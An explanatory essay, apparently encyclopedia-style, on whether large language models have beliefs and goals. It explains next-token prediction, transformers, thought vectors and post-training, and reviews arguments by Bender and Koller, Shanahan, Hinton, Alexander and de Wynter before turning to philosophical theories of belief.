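# Do large language models have beliefs and goals? Thought vectors and next-token prediction

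## What are thought vectors and next-token prediction?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. Its developers set up billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training procedure changes them until the network does well at its task. The developers do not write grammar rules or lists of facts into it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models.

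Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether large language models have beliefs and goals, and their arguments often refer to next-token prediction and thought vectors. Next-token prediction is the task on which developers first train a model. The model assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next, given the text so far. "Thought vector" is computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's name for a list of numbers that a network computes while it processes a sentence and that, in his view, captures what the sentence means. Some people hold that a system that only predicts text cannot believe or want anything. Others hold that the vectors inside it, or the way it behaves, already amount to beliefs and goals. Whether a model believes something is a separate question from whether it is conscious.

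### From a sentence to the next token

Nearly all large language models today are transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. The steps they take are easier to follow with an example sentence, "John threw a ball for charity". The computer scientist Jerome Feldman used it in the 1980s to show how a network might handle ambiguity, and the journalist Robert Wright revisits it in Nonzero's *The Hidden Source of AI’s Emerging Power*. "Threw" can mean hurled or hosted, and a "ball" can be a toy or a dance. Only the last word, "charity", shows that John hosted a dance. Suppose a model has to continue the text "John threw a ball for charity, and the guests".

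A small separate program, the tokeniser, cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This text would typically become ten tokens, nine words and a comma, though a rarer word such as "philanthropists" might take two or three. Every token comes from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. The model looks up each token in a table to find its embedding, which is a vector, or list, of some thousands of numbers. In a 2023 radio interview, On the Media's *How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, Hinton explained that embeddings are attractive because two vectors can resemble each other, whereas one can tell only whether two symbols are the same or different. At this stage "ball" has the same embedding whichever kind of ball John threw.

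From here on, the model keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at each of the ten positions. The vectors go through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from them and adds the result back in. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 96 layers and 12,288 numbers in each vector.

Each layer first uses attention to move information from one position to another. To update the position of "guests", the layer derives one vector from that position (the query) and one from each position up to and including it (the keys). It multiplies the query by each key, number by number, and adds up the products. The larger the sum, the closer the match, and the more information the layer copies from that key's position into the stream at "guests". In an interview with the University of Edinburgh (2024), Hinton described this comparison of two vectors as a basic operation that makes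 neural networks much more powerful; the simple networks of the 1960s could not compute whether two inputs were the same. After attention, a feed-forward network works on each position separately and adds its result to the stream.

Attention in these models runs only from a token to earlier ones. The vector at "ball" therefore contains nothing from "charity", which comes two tokens later, so the model can settle that John hosted a dance only at "charity" or later. In Feldman's design, the dance sense of "ball" had its own node, linked to the node for "charity", and Wright assumed at the time that a person who knew the language would have to add such links. If a transformer's layers separate the two senses, they do so with weights learned in training rather than links added by a person.

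After the last layer the model takes the vector at the final position, "guests", and matches it against a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. Each match gives a score. The softmax function then turns scores into probabilities, by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

For example, a vocabulary might have just three tokens, with invented scores of 2 for "danced", 1 for "arrived" and 0 for "caught". Raising e to each score gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each of these by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 5 to all three scores would not change them. A token that scores one point higher than another is always 2.72 times as likely.

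The network's computation ends with these probabilities. Ordinary software then draws a token at random according to them, so "danced" comes up about two times in three. Operators can concentrate the probabilities on the likeliest tokens or spread them more evenly by dividing all the scores by a number, called the temperature, before the softmax. The probability of "danced" is 0.87 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.51 at a temperature of 2. The software adds the drawn token to the text, runs the network again on the resulting eleven tokens, and repeats the process until it draws a token that marks the end.

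### Pretraining and post-training

In pretraining, the model processes existing text, which for a large model amounts to trillions of tokens. At each position, the training procedure compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. In the example, the penalty would be 0.41 if the next token were "danced" and 2.41 if it were "caught". The procedure then changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. Hinton's slides, *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, introduce the method by first describing an impractical one, which is to change one weight a little, see whether the network does better, and keep the change if it does. Backpropagation instead passes the error backwards through the layers to calculate the effects of changing each of the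 weights in one go. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text of any kind. If someone types in a question, the model may continue with an answer or with four more questions, as on an exam sheet.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually begin by training the model on chosen examples of good replies, still using next-token prediction. Training then makes the model's own replies more probable if people or other models prefer them to alternatives, or if they succeed at a task with a checkable result, such as writing a program that must pass its tests. At this stage the model still produces one token at a time from a list of probabilities, but it is no longer trained to match the next token of an existing text. "Next-token predictor" therefore describes exactly how a base model was trained but only partly how an assistant was, which complicates the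 argument that prediction excludes belief.

### Where "thought vector" comes from

The phrase "thought vector" is older than the transformer and comes from machine translation. Around 2014, the neural networks used there needed inputs and outputs of a fixed size, but sentences vary in length. Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le got round this in *Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2014) with a pair of networks. An encoder reads the English sentence one word at a time, updating a single state vector. A decoder starts from the encoder's final state and writes the French. That one vector is the decoder's only information about the English sentence. It reflects word order, unlike an average of the word vectors, which is the same for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". Dive into Deep Learning's *Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* recounts that Sutskever and his colleagues fed the English in backwards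 so that its opening words would be only a few steps from the opening words of the translation.

In a review of deep learning for *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) write that an English encoder can be trained so that its final state is "a good representation of the thought expressed by the sentence". They call this state a thought vector. They use "thought" narrowly, for what an English sentence expresses and shares with its French translation, and the passage does not discuss belief. The practical test of the vector is whether a decoder can produce good French from it.

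The translation system that used thought vectors also worked by next-word prediction. The decoder that LeCun and colleagues describe outputs a probability distribution for the first French word, takes in the word drawn from it, outputs a distribution for the second word, and continues until it produces a full stop. Course slides by Guerzhoy, taken from Sutskever, give the training objective as the log probability of the correct translation given the source, which is the pretraining penalty of language models with the sign reversed.

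In the week before *Nature* printed the review on 28 May 2015, Hinton, who then worked at Google, put the idea more boldly to a newspaper. "I think you can capture a thought by a vector," he says in The Guardian's *Google a step closer to developing machines with human-like intelligence* (2015), though he grants that many people would argue against it. According to the article, each word has a position in a "meaning space", and a sentence is a path between such positions. Software can condense the path into one vector, then unfold that vector into a path through the French version of the space. As an illustration, Hinton said that subtracting the vector for France from the vector for Paris and adding the vector for Italy gives Rome. This regularity is striking, but it concerns the vectors of single words, so it is not evidence about whether one vector can hold a whole sentence.

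Hinton was due to speak at the Royal Society in London that week. Datanami's *Can Thought Vectors Deliver Human-Level Reasoning?* quotes two proposals from the talk. With a vector for each sentence, a search engine could search documents by meaning as well as by words. A network that worked on the sequence of sentence vectors in a document might come to model "natural reasoning", the way one thought leads to another. Hinton added that human-level understanding would probably take trillions of connections; the largest networks at the time had billions.

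These ideas rest on a view about people as well as machines. *Deep Learning for AI*, by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, distinguishes a logic-inspired tradition, which treats step-by-step reasoning with hand-designed symbols as the essence of intelligence, from a brain-inspired one, which puts learning representations first. Hinton applies the brain-inspired view fully to human thought. In his slides, he says that a thought is a big pattern of neural activity and nothing like a symbolic expression. He says people refer to the pattern by a string of words that causes it, or that it causes, and then mistake the words for the thought. He told On the Media that words are just pointers to vectors of activity, and he dismissed as "complete nonsense" the idea that thought is close to language, which he attributed to the linguist Noam Chomsky.

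Even if Hinton is right about what thoughts are made of, it takes a further step to show that the network has beliefs. An encoder would compute a vector for "The moon is made of cheese" just as it would for "The moon orbits the earth", and the decoder would translate both. A person can believe what a sentence expresses, doubt it, hope for it, or merely translate it. Philosophers call stances such as believing and hoping propositional attitudes. The translation network's vector captures, at best, what the sentence expresses. The 2015 accounts don't identify any of these vectors as something the network takes to be true.

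### What transformers changed

The single vector was the design's weak point. According to Packt's textbook chapter *Seq2seq with attention*, which uses "thought vector" for the encoder's final state, that state holds more information about the latest words than about the earliest, so translation worked for short sentences but got worse for long ones. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio addressed this with attention. Their network keeps a vector for every word of the source, and the decoder draws on different ones as it writes. A tutorial on NVIDIA's developer site explains that each of these vectors still takes in the whole sentence but best preserves the words near its own position. In the same review that speaks of a thought vector, LeCun and colleagues predicted early on that networks would understand sentences much better once they learned to attend to one part at a time.

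Transformers dropped the single running state altogether and instead compute one vector per position and layer. For the ten tokens about John and his guests, GPT-3 would compute 960 of them, not counting the embeddings or the intermediate results within layers. The vector at the last position perhaps has the best claim to be the thought, because it can draw on the whole text. But by the final layer it serves to produce scores for the next token, and the model can still use all the other positions when it predicts the token after that. One could also choose a middle layer, an average over positions, or the whole collection, and no convention favours any of these. "Thought vector" therefore has no fixed technical meaning now, and anyone who bases an argument about current models on thought vectors should specify which vectors they mean.

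Other terms now cover parts of what "thought vector" meant. A sentence embedding (or text embedding) is one vector for a whole passage, and search software uses it much as Hinton proposed in 2015. A machine-learning director whom Datanami interviewed already treated "sentence vector" and "thought vector" as synonyms. "Activation vector" and "hidden state" refer to what a network computes at one layer and one position, without implying that the numbers mean anything. Researchers who look for meaning in activation vectors speak of features or directions, working from the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of possible vectors and that one vector can combine many concepts. How well their methods can read such vectors is an empirical question. A "chain of thought" is text that a model writes out before its answer, so it consists of tokens and is not a thought vector.

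### The task and the computation

The term "next-token prediction" specifies a task's input, its output and how pretraining scores the result, but not how a system does the task. Systems that predict the next word can compute it in very different ways. The older method, which LeCun and colleagues contrast with neural networks, was to count how often short sequences of words occur. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion different three-word sequences, so most of them never appear in any collection of text. Counting also treats each word as an indivisible item, so a program that has often seen "on Tuesday" is no better at predicting "on Wednesday". By contrast, a neural network that learns to predict the next word in news stories ends up with very similar vectors for the two days, without being told that they have anything in common.

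Having these vectors also doesn't mean that a network predicts words. Networks that classify photographs compute vectors of activity too, but they predict no words. In the captioning systems of 2015, an image network passed such a vector to a language network, much as the translation encoder passed on its final state.

Training links the two descriptions of language models, since the vectors take the shape they do because that shape helps with prediction. Wright (2026) emphasizes in *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983* that nobody gives the models a dictionary, yet they develop a system for representing what words mean by getting better at predicting the next word. Three years earlier, in Nonzero, he granted that "fancy auto-complete" may be a roughly accurate description of language models and objected only to the conclusion that they have no grasp of meaning. He also admitted that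 he could not tell how much of Hinton's account was established and how much was informed hypothesis.

In an interview with On the Media, Hinton gave the example of a ChatGPT reply that described losing a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence and said the socks were endowed with rights "by their manufacturer". He concluded that the model has sensible vectors for socks, manufacturers, God and creation. He may well be right, but he inferred this from the reply and did not examine the vectors themselves.

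A person can accept that a language model predicts the next token and that it represents meaning as vectors, and still not know whether it believes anything. The argument that it can't, because it only predicts the next token, depends on a further claim about what training on prediction can produce inside a network. People who cite the vectors as evidence of beliefs or goals have to explain what a pattern of activity must do, besides carry the meaning of a sentence, to count as a belief or a goal.

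## Does training to predict text rule out beliefs and goals?

The fact that a language model only predicts tokens doesn't by itself show that it can't believe or want anything. A weather service's computers also only predict, and they do it by tracking pressure and humidity. To rule out beliefs, critics have to explain why predicting text in particular would exclude them. Some appeal to a claim about meaning, others to a claim about truth.

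### The octopus and the parrot

The most developed argument from meaning comes from two computational linguists, Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (the initials stand for natural language understanding). They call marks on a page, pixels and speech sounds the form of language. Meaning, in their definition, is a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the purposes for which people use those expressions. To understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it. If someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns a window, which is not a piece of language. Their argument can be set out like this:

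1. The training data of a language model consist only of form.
2. Meaning relates form to something outside language.
3. Data that show only one side of a relation do not give a learner enough to work out the relation.
4. So a system that learns only from form cannot learn meaning.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which Bender and Koller support with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. The octopus knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

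Small talk goes well, because the replies only have to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. The octopus cannot build one, because it does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but it can still give a plausible reply, "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said when A talked about ropes. Finally, a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller say that the octopus would fail here, and that its earlier replies made sense only because A assumed they came from someone who meant something by them.

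Bender and Koller typed the bear message into a demonstration of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, and it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Current assistants give usable advice in response to the same message, which counts against the prediction that conversation would expose a system like the octopus. This doesn't challenge the definition of meaning, and Bender and Koller could say that an assistant was trained on far more text about bears than the octopus had seen. But their argument now depends on the third premise, with little support from observable failures.

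A second thought experiment tests that premise on a simpler case. Suppose developers train a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but give it no compiler and no examples of what any program outputs. Bender and Koller take the meaning of a program to be the function from its inputs to its outputs, which the training data deliberately omits. Real code collections, however, include tests that state what a function should return for a given input, and comments that describe what the code does. Recipes and laboratory reports similarly pair descriptions of what people did with descriptions of what happened. Bender and Koller can answer that a description of a result is still form. The disagreement is then about how much of the relation between words and things a learner can reconstruct from the way many descriptions fit together, which a definition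 can't settle.

If Bender and Koller are right, a model doesn't understand the sentences it produces, so those sentences don't express beliefs of its own. But this doesn't show that the model has no beliefs at all. A dog can presumably believe that there is food in its bowl without recovering anyone's communicative intent.

The slogan for this position, "stochastic parrot", comes from a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues. ("Stochastic" means randomly determined.) *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* describes a language model as stitching together linguistic forms from its training data according to how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning. The argument's first premise is that the model recombines forms without access to what they mean. The second is that coherent output is no sign of understanding, because readers supply the coherence. The conclusion is that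 the model understands nothing. The octopus story is meant to establish roughly the first premise, so the slogan adds little independent support.

The philosophers Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) point out in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that "stochastic parrot" and "just a next-token predictor" are different charges, though people often treat them as the same. Parrots mimic sounds without predicting anything, while a mechanism that predicts words could, at least in principle, use their meanings to do it.

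*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) makes a more cautious argument that also covers goals. Developers train these models from start to finish to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs the models have are about statistical correlations between tokens, and any implicit intentions are to predict the missing token. On this view, a model might have beliefs and goals, but they would only concern tokens. The argument relies on a weak inference from what a model was trained to do to what its beliefs and goals are about.

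### Shanahan's bare model

Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London focuses on truth in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). He distinguishes the "bare-bones" model, a function from a sequence of tokens to probabilities, from the chat system that developers build around it. The bare model completes "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the destruction of the ring with "the Shire", and "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". To a reader, the first is a historical fact, the second is a fact about a novel, and the third is a line from a rhyme. The model treats all three the same way, by computing what is likely to come next in human text.

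Shanahan concludes that knowing "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. If the two were the same, then someone who knew that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" would thereby know that twinkle twinkle little, which is nonsense. His argument is roughly this:

1. A system has beliefs about the world only if it can update them appropriately in the light of evidence from that world.
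2. A bare language model has no access to an external reality against which to measure its words, and no other outside standard of truth, such as agreement with other speakers.
3. So a bare language model has no beliefs about the world.

He makes a similar claim about goals. A simple question-answering system, he says, has no communicative intent because it doesn't know that a person is asking the questions or reading the answers.

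Shanahan anticipates the objection that a network might, in learning to predict, develop mechanisms that count as beliefs. He replies that whatever those mechanisms are, they cannot in themselves be sensitive to whether a sequence of words is true. This is the most doubtful step in his argument. True statements about a subject tend to fit together, and they are more common in encyclopedias than on conspiracy forums. A mechanism that separated true statements from false ones could therefore help with prediction, and experiments are needed to find out whether networks contain one. Shanahan can still insist that such a mechanism would depend on the world only through what people wrote about it.

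Some readers took him to have shown that chatbots can't have beliefs. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, rejects that reading. He says he was asking when it is appropriate to use the word "belief" without caveats, and that he never meant "just a next-token predictor" as a verdict on what a chatbot really is. His model case for the word is a person who, asked whether the pot over there is full, goes and looks, and reports back. A text-only chatbot can't do that. The word becomes more apt as developers add visual input, the ability to retrieve web pages and run code, and finally a body, whether a robot's or an avatar's. (He has also suggested treating a chatbot's apparent beliefs as part of a role it plays.)

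Many current assistants accept images, search the web and run programs, so they rank well above the bottom of Shanahan's scale. His 2022 argument may well be right about the bare model, but hardly anyone who asks whether ChatGPT believes things means the bare model.

### What a good predictor has to track

Hinton and Sutskever have both replied to the critics, in talks and interviews, that predicting text well requires modelling whatever produced it. Sutskever's example is a detective novel that breaks off as the detective is about to name the murderer. A model must infer something about the plot to give the right name a high probability.

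The reply depends on what pretraining actually rewards. Over a text of T tokens, the training procedure lowers the average of the penalties for the separate tokens:

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ_t log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here θ stands for the network's weights and x_t for the token at position t. If a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the penalties are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, 0.77. Multiplying the probabilities instead gives 0.1, the model's probability for the whole text. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) explains that next-token probabilities fix the probability of any string in this way. Lowering the loss on a document is therefore the same as raising the probability of the whole document, and a model that guesses each word plausibly but fails to follow the overall text gets larger penalties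 on later tokens.

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) contains a related theorem. If a test can tell a model's continuations from real ones, then the model's next-token loss can be lowered. A model whose loss couldn't be lowered this way would write continuations that the test couldn't tell from real text. This is a strong claim about what such a model writes, but it doesn't specify how the model produces that text.

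A small example shows why hidden facts matter to prediction. Someone picks one of two coins at random. One lands heads with probability 0.9, the other with probability 0.5. The predictor sees the record of tosses and never the coin. Suppose the first three tosses are heads. The biased coin produces three heads with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and the fair coin with probability 0.5³ = 0.125. Both coins were equally likely at the start, so the probability that this is the biased coin is

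0.729 / (0.729 + 0.125) ≈ 0.85

and the probability that the next toss is heads is

0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.5 ≈ 0.84.

If the fourth toss comes up tails, the probability that the coin is the biased one drops to 0.54. A predictor that ignored the record would always give heads a probability of 0.7, the average for the two coins. After three heads, its expected loss on the next toss is 0.49, compared with 0.44 for a predictor that uses the record to calculate the probability of each coin. No predictor that sees only the record can do better on average than this second one. Its forecast for heads rises and falls with the probability that the coin is biased, although the record doesn't identify the coin.

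This is a fact about an ideal predictor, and a trained network may not work the same way. Training lowers the loss in small steps on a finite amount of text and isn't guaranteed to reach the minimum. Even a network that forecast perfectly could use a different method. Three tosses can come out in only eight ways, so a table with eight stored numbers would forecast the fourth toss just as well as the calculation does.

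The table quickly becomes too large as records get longer, since thirty tosses can come out in more than a billion ways. The calculation stays easy at any length, because each head multiplies the odds in favour of the biased coin by 1.8 and each tail multiplies them by 0.2. Text is much more like the long record, since most of the passages a model processes have never occurred before. That seems to be the best general reason to expect networks to develop compact ways of tracking whatever shaped a text, but researchers have to look inside networks to find out whether they do.

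A predictor may track a hidden fact without believing it. Anyone can work out the odds on the coin from the 0.84 in the table, so the table carries information about the coin too, but few people would say the table believes the coin is biased. The octopus problem also remains. A predictor trained only on the letters H and T would make the same forecasts if they stood for humid and temperate days. It has learned the structure of the process behind the record, and Bender and Koller want to know what connects that structure to coins. Human writing has far more structure than a string of tosses, and perhaps only one world fits it. Hinton and Sutskever's reply doesn't establish that, but it makes the third premise of the octopus argument seem much less obvious.

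### A confusion of levels

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks the critics confuse what a system was trained to do with what goes on inside it. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), he compares training with evolution. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person working on a maths problem isn't thinking about reproduction, and a monk can choose celibacy.

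Alexander also compares a language model's training to human learning. According to predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience, the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts its connections when it gets the prediction wrong. A child may learn to add partly by predicting what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but later the child simply adds. Alexander expects the inside of a language model to look more like the adding than like a thought about which token comes next. He cites Anthropic researchers who studied how Claude predicts line breaks, a literal case of next-token prediction, and found that the model represents the quantities involved as positions on helical curves and compares them by rotating the curves.

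The comparison with evolution is a good answer to the claim that a model's beliefs could only be about tokens, because the same reasoning would limit human beliefs to survival and reproduction. But it gives no positive reason to think a model has beliefs. Bacteria are also products of selection for reproduction, and few people think they believe anything. Since optimisation for one narrow outcome has produced some things that have beliefs and others that don't, one has to examine a language model itself to tell whether it has them.

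Alexander admits that the evolution analogy is "slightly off". Evolution designed the brain's learning methods, whereas next-token prediction is itself a learning method, so the counterpart of evolution would be the companies that design the models. Next-token prediction is closer to predictive coding, but the two differ in a way that matters for belief. A child's sensory input comes from the world and changes with what she does. If she thinks a cup is empty, she can tip it over and find out. The text used in pretraining already exists, and the model's output doesn't change which token comes next. A person also keeps learning from mistaken predictions throughout life, while developers normally leave a model's weights fixed once people are using it.

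The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues base their view of language models on this difference. As Programmable Mutter's *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* summarises it, the models don't update directly on feedback from physical reality, so children are better at discovering new causal relationships. Gopnik and her colleagues therefore class the models with writing, print and libraries, as technologies that pass on what people have found out. That description fits pretraining well, but it is less apt when a model tries things during training and learns from the results.

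Grzankowski and colleagues defend the levels reply without appealing to brains. They argue that if the lowest level of description were the right one, a language model would be a system that does linear algebra, not a next-token predictor. People call it a predictor because developers adjusted its weights to make it predict well. But developers then adjust the weights again to make it good at answering questions and giving advice, so by the same standard the model is a question-answerer.

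They illustrate this with two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when its makers redesigned it for play, adding colours and moulds. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but the company seems never to have changed the formula for that purpose, so Grzankowski and colleagues still count it as a water displacer. They say language models are like Play-Doh. They also say that "it predicts tokens" is a poor explanation of what particular models can do. A model trained on baseball and one trained on baking both predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain why only the baseball model can tell you who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s.

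Both points count against the claim that language models "just" predict text, but they don't show that the models have beliefs. Answering questions isn't enough, since a talking clock does that too, and Grzankowski and colleagues explicitly set aside whether models are sensitive to meaning. The Play-Doh argument also doesn't apply to a base model, which hasn't been retrained to do anything else.

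They then compare language models with natural selection through a simple case of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries responses at random and strengthens those that succeed. Pretraining is a poor example of this because the text supplies the correct token at every step, so the system doesn't try anything. The comparison suits post-training much better.

### Training for reward

In the reinforcement learning used in post-training, a model's reply y to a task x earns a score R, from a set of tests or from a second model that imitates people's preferences. Training aims to make the expected score as high as possible:

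J(θ) = E[R(x, y)], where the model itself draws y from p_θ(y | x)

In the simplest method, each update moves the weights in the direction

R(x, y) · Σ_t ∇_θ log p_θ(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

The symbol ∇_θ means the direction of change in the weights that most steeply increases the quantity after it. The log probability is the same quantity as in the pretraining loss. If R were always 1 and y were an existing text, this update would push the weights in the same direction as pretraining. But in reinforcement learning, the model writes y, and the reward determines how strongly the update reinforces it.

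The two objectives can pull apart. Suppose programmers solve a certain task in two ways, and seven out of ten use a version with a bug. The pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives the faulty program a probability of 0.7 and the correct one 0.3, because those are the real frequencies. Now suppose that a program earns a reward of 1 if it passes its tests and 0 if it fails. The expected reward is then simply the probability of the correct program, and it is highest when that probability is 1. As a forecast of what programmers write, 1 would be badly wrong. It no longer works as a forecast at all, only as a measure of how readily the model produces that program. (In practice developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, so training may stop somewhere in between.)

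McGoldrick (2026), in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, makes the same point with chess. A program that has learned from grandmaster games to predict a grandmaster's next move is a next-move predictor. An idealised engine that has explored every possible game and picks the move most likely to win also produces one move at a time, but it would be strange to call it a next-move predictor.

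In his 2022 paper, Shanahan thinks that later training changes little. He imagines a politician, Boris Frump, whom half the public adores and half detests. A bare model might complete "Boris Frump is a" with praise or an insult. After training on the preferences of raters who like neutral replies, it writes something like "a well-known politician". Shanahan describes the result as a model of human language with a slightly skewed distribution, equivalent to one trained on extra texts of the kind the raters approve of.

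A weakness of the argument is that any system that assigns probabilities to its next step can be described as predicting some imaginary record, even if only the record of its own behaviour. McGoldrick's chess engine, for example, would be predicting the games of a player who always makes the best move. If "predictor" applies to everything that acts step by step, calling a system a predictor gives no reason to deny that it has beliefs.

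Reinforcement learning also bears on Shanahan's demand for an outside standard. Whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on what anyone has written about it, so training on test results checks a model against something other than text. This check is narrow, and it operates during training but not necessarily when someone uses the model. Training on human preferences is a weaker check, because raters can approve of a false answer.

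The levels reply also means that a model trained for reward need not want reward. Evolution favoured people who had children, and plenty of people don't want any. A reward-based objective makes it easier to see how training could produce a system that works towards outcomes, but it doesn't establish which outcomes, if any, the system works towards.

### A neural network in Age of Empires II

Adrian de Wynter, a researcher at Microsoft and the University of York, has a different complaint, which is that much research on human-like traits in language models can't establish what it claims to. To make the point, he built and trained a small neural network inside a strategy game, as described in *If LLMs Have Human-Like Attributes, Then So Does Age of Empires II* (2026).

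The Decoder's *Microsoft researcher builds a working neural network out of goats* describes how de Wynter used the game's scenario editor to make logic gates out of goats, fences and ice. A goat on grass stands for 0 and a goat on a bridge for 1. He combined three of the gates into a network that learned AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. He also proved that an idealised version of the game could carry out any computation a computer can. In principle, then, someone could run a whole language model in it, or get the 667,000 people of Greater Boston to run one by texting each other the steps. The answers would be the same, but hardly anyone would feel that the goats were afraid or that Boston felt empathy.

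De Wynter argues that how human a system seems depends partly on its packaging, such as quick replies and a familiar chat window, and that researchers often fail to allow for this. He doesn't claim that language models lack human-like traits. He examined 315 papers from mid-2024 to mid-2026, which he had filtered with the help of the language model GPT-5.2. By his count, 57 per cent assumed human-like traits at the outset and 36 per cent concluded that models have them. Among the 47 papers that were specifically about such traits, 77 per cent reached that conclusion. The assumption is common, then, but it could still be true. A high rate of positive findings could result from biased methods, a reluctance to publish negative results, or models having some of the traits.

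He also argues that if researchers assume a model has a trait and their experiment then supports it, the reasoning is circular, and that if the experiment fails, they can't tell whether the assumption was wrong or the experiment was faulty. The charge of circularity is fair when the assumption guarantees the result, as when a study counts any fluent answer as understanding. But researchers can also suppose that a model has a certain belief and predict how it will behave in a new situation, which isn't circular because the prediction can turn out to be wrong. A failed prediction always leaves some doubt about whether the assumption or the experiment was at fault. The same is true in physics, and scientists deal with it by repeating the test with other methods.

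The goats example doesn't prove that a language model can't believe anything. If a computer could in principle do whatever a human brain does when a person believes something, so could the goats, given enough of them and enough time. The absurdity of goats having beliefs would then count equally against people having them. A reader commenting on Language Log's *Annals of Anthropomorphism* (2026) argued similarly that if a program is conscious, it remains conscious on slower hardware, since the computation is the same.

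One can resist this conclusion by denying that the brain's relevant activity is computation, or by holding that belief needs more than computation, such as live contact with the world. On Shanahan's view, the second reason counts against attributing beliefs to a language model made of goats, because it might take centuries to report whether the pot is full, and by then the answer would be useless. But these are positions about what belief requires, and the goat example provides no argument for any of them.

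De Wynter makes the more modest recommendation that researchers report what a model does under stated conditions and set explicit measurement criteria before they interpret it. For belief, that means deciding in advance what a model would have to do or contain to count as believing something, and which results would show that it doesn't.

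## What counts as a belief or a goal?

Suppose a delivery company uses a language model to direct its vans. The model reads a notice on the council's website, writes "The Mill Lane bridge is closed", and plans a route that crosses the river further north. We would naturally say that the model believes the bridge is closed and wants the van to reach its address. Whether this is literally true depends on what it takes to believe or want something, which philosophers were arguing about long before language models existed.

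### Fitting the world and changing it

Believing and wanting are both propositional attitudes, stances towards something that can be true or false, such as that the bridge is closed. They differ in what ought to change when the attitude and the world don't match. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated this in 1957 with a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and notes down what he buys. If the man has butter on his list but picks up margarine, he should change what is in the basket. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has picked up margarine, the detective should change the note. A belief is like the detective's notes, because it is supposed to fit the world, while a desire is like the shopping list, because the person who has it tries to make the world fit it.

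In the delivery case, if the council reopens the bridge and the model learns of it, the model should stop treating the bridge as closed. If a fallen tree blocks the northern road, the model should look for another route to the same destination. Much simpler devices also show this pattern. A thermostat has a reading, which should match the temperature of the room, and a setting, which the heating makes the room match. Most people would require more than this before attributing beliefs and desires, and the theories disagree about what else is needed.

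The detour alone also doesn't reveal what the model believes. A model that wanted a photograph of an empty bridge would respond to the same belief by sending the van straight to Mill Lane. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defines belief and desire in terms of each other. On his account, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. An observer therefore has to work out the model's beliefs and goals together.

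### Representationalism

Representationalists hold that a belief is an internal state that represents something and has the right causes and effects. Eric Schwitzgebel, who defends a rival theory, has written that probably most philosophers of mind accept some form of this view. Its best-known defender was Jerry Fodor, who set three conditions for a psychological theory to count as positing beliefs and desires. The states it posits must have contents, so that a belief can be true or false and a desire can be satisfied or not. They must cause things. And common-sense generalisations about them must be largely true, such as that people who want to cross a river and believe one bridge is closed tend to look for another.

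For the delivery model to believe that the bridge is closed, something in its activation vectors must represent the closed bridge, and that representation must help cause the model to send the van north. Suppose researchers find a candidate and alter it while the model runs, so that it represents an open bridge instead. If the model now routes the van over Mill Lane and stops warning customers about delays, the candidate passes a serious test. If the model writes "the bridge is open" but still sends the van north, the candidate affects the model's statements but not its planning.

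What makes a vector represent a bridge is a separate dispute, but representing something isn't enough to count as believing it. A model that continues a novel in which the Mill Lane bridge is closed may represent a closed bridge too, but it shouldn't divert any vans because of it. A representationalist therefore has to find some difference between the model's state when it reads the council's notice and its state when it reads the novel.

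### Dispositionalism

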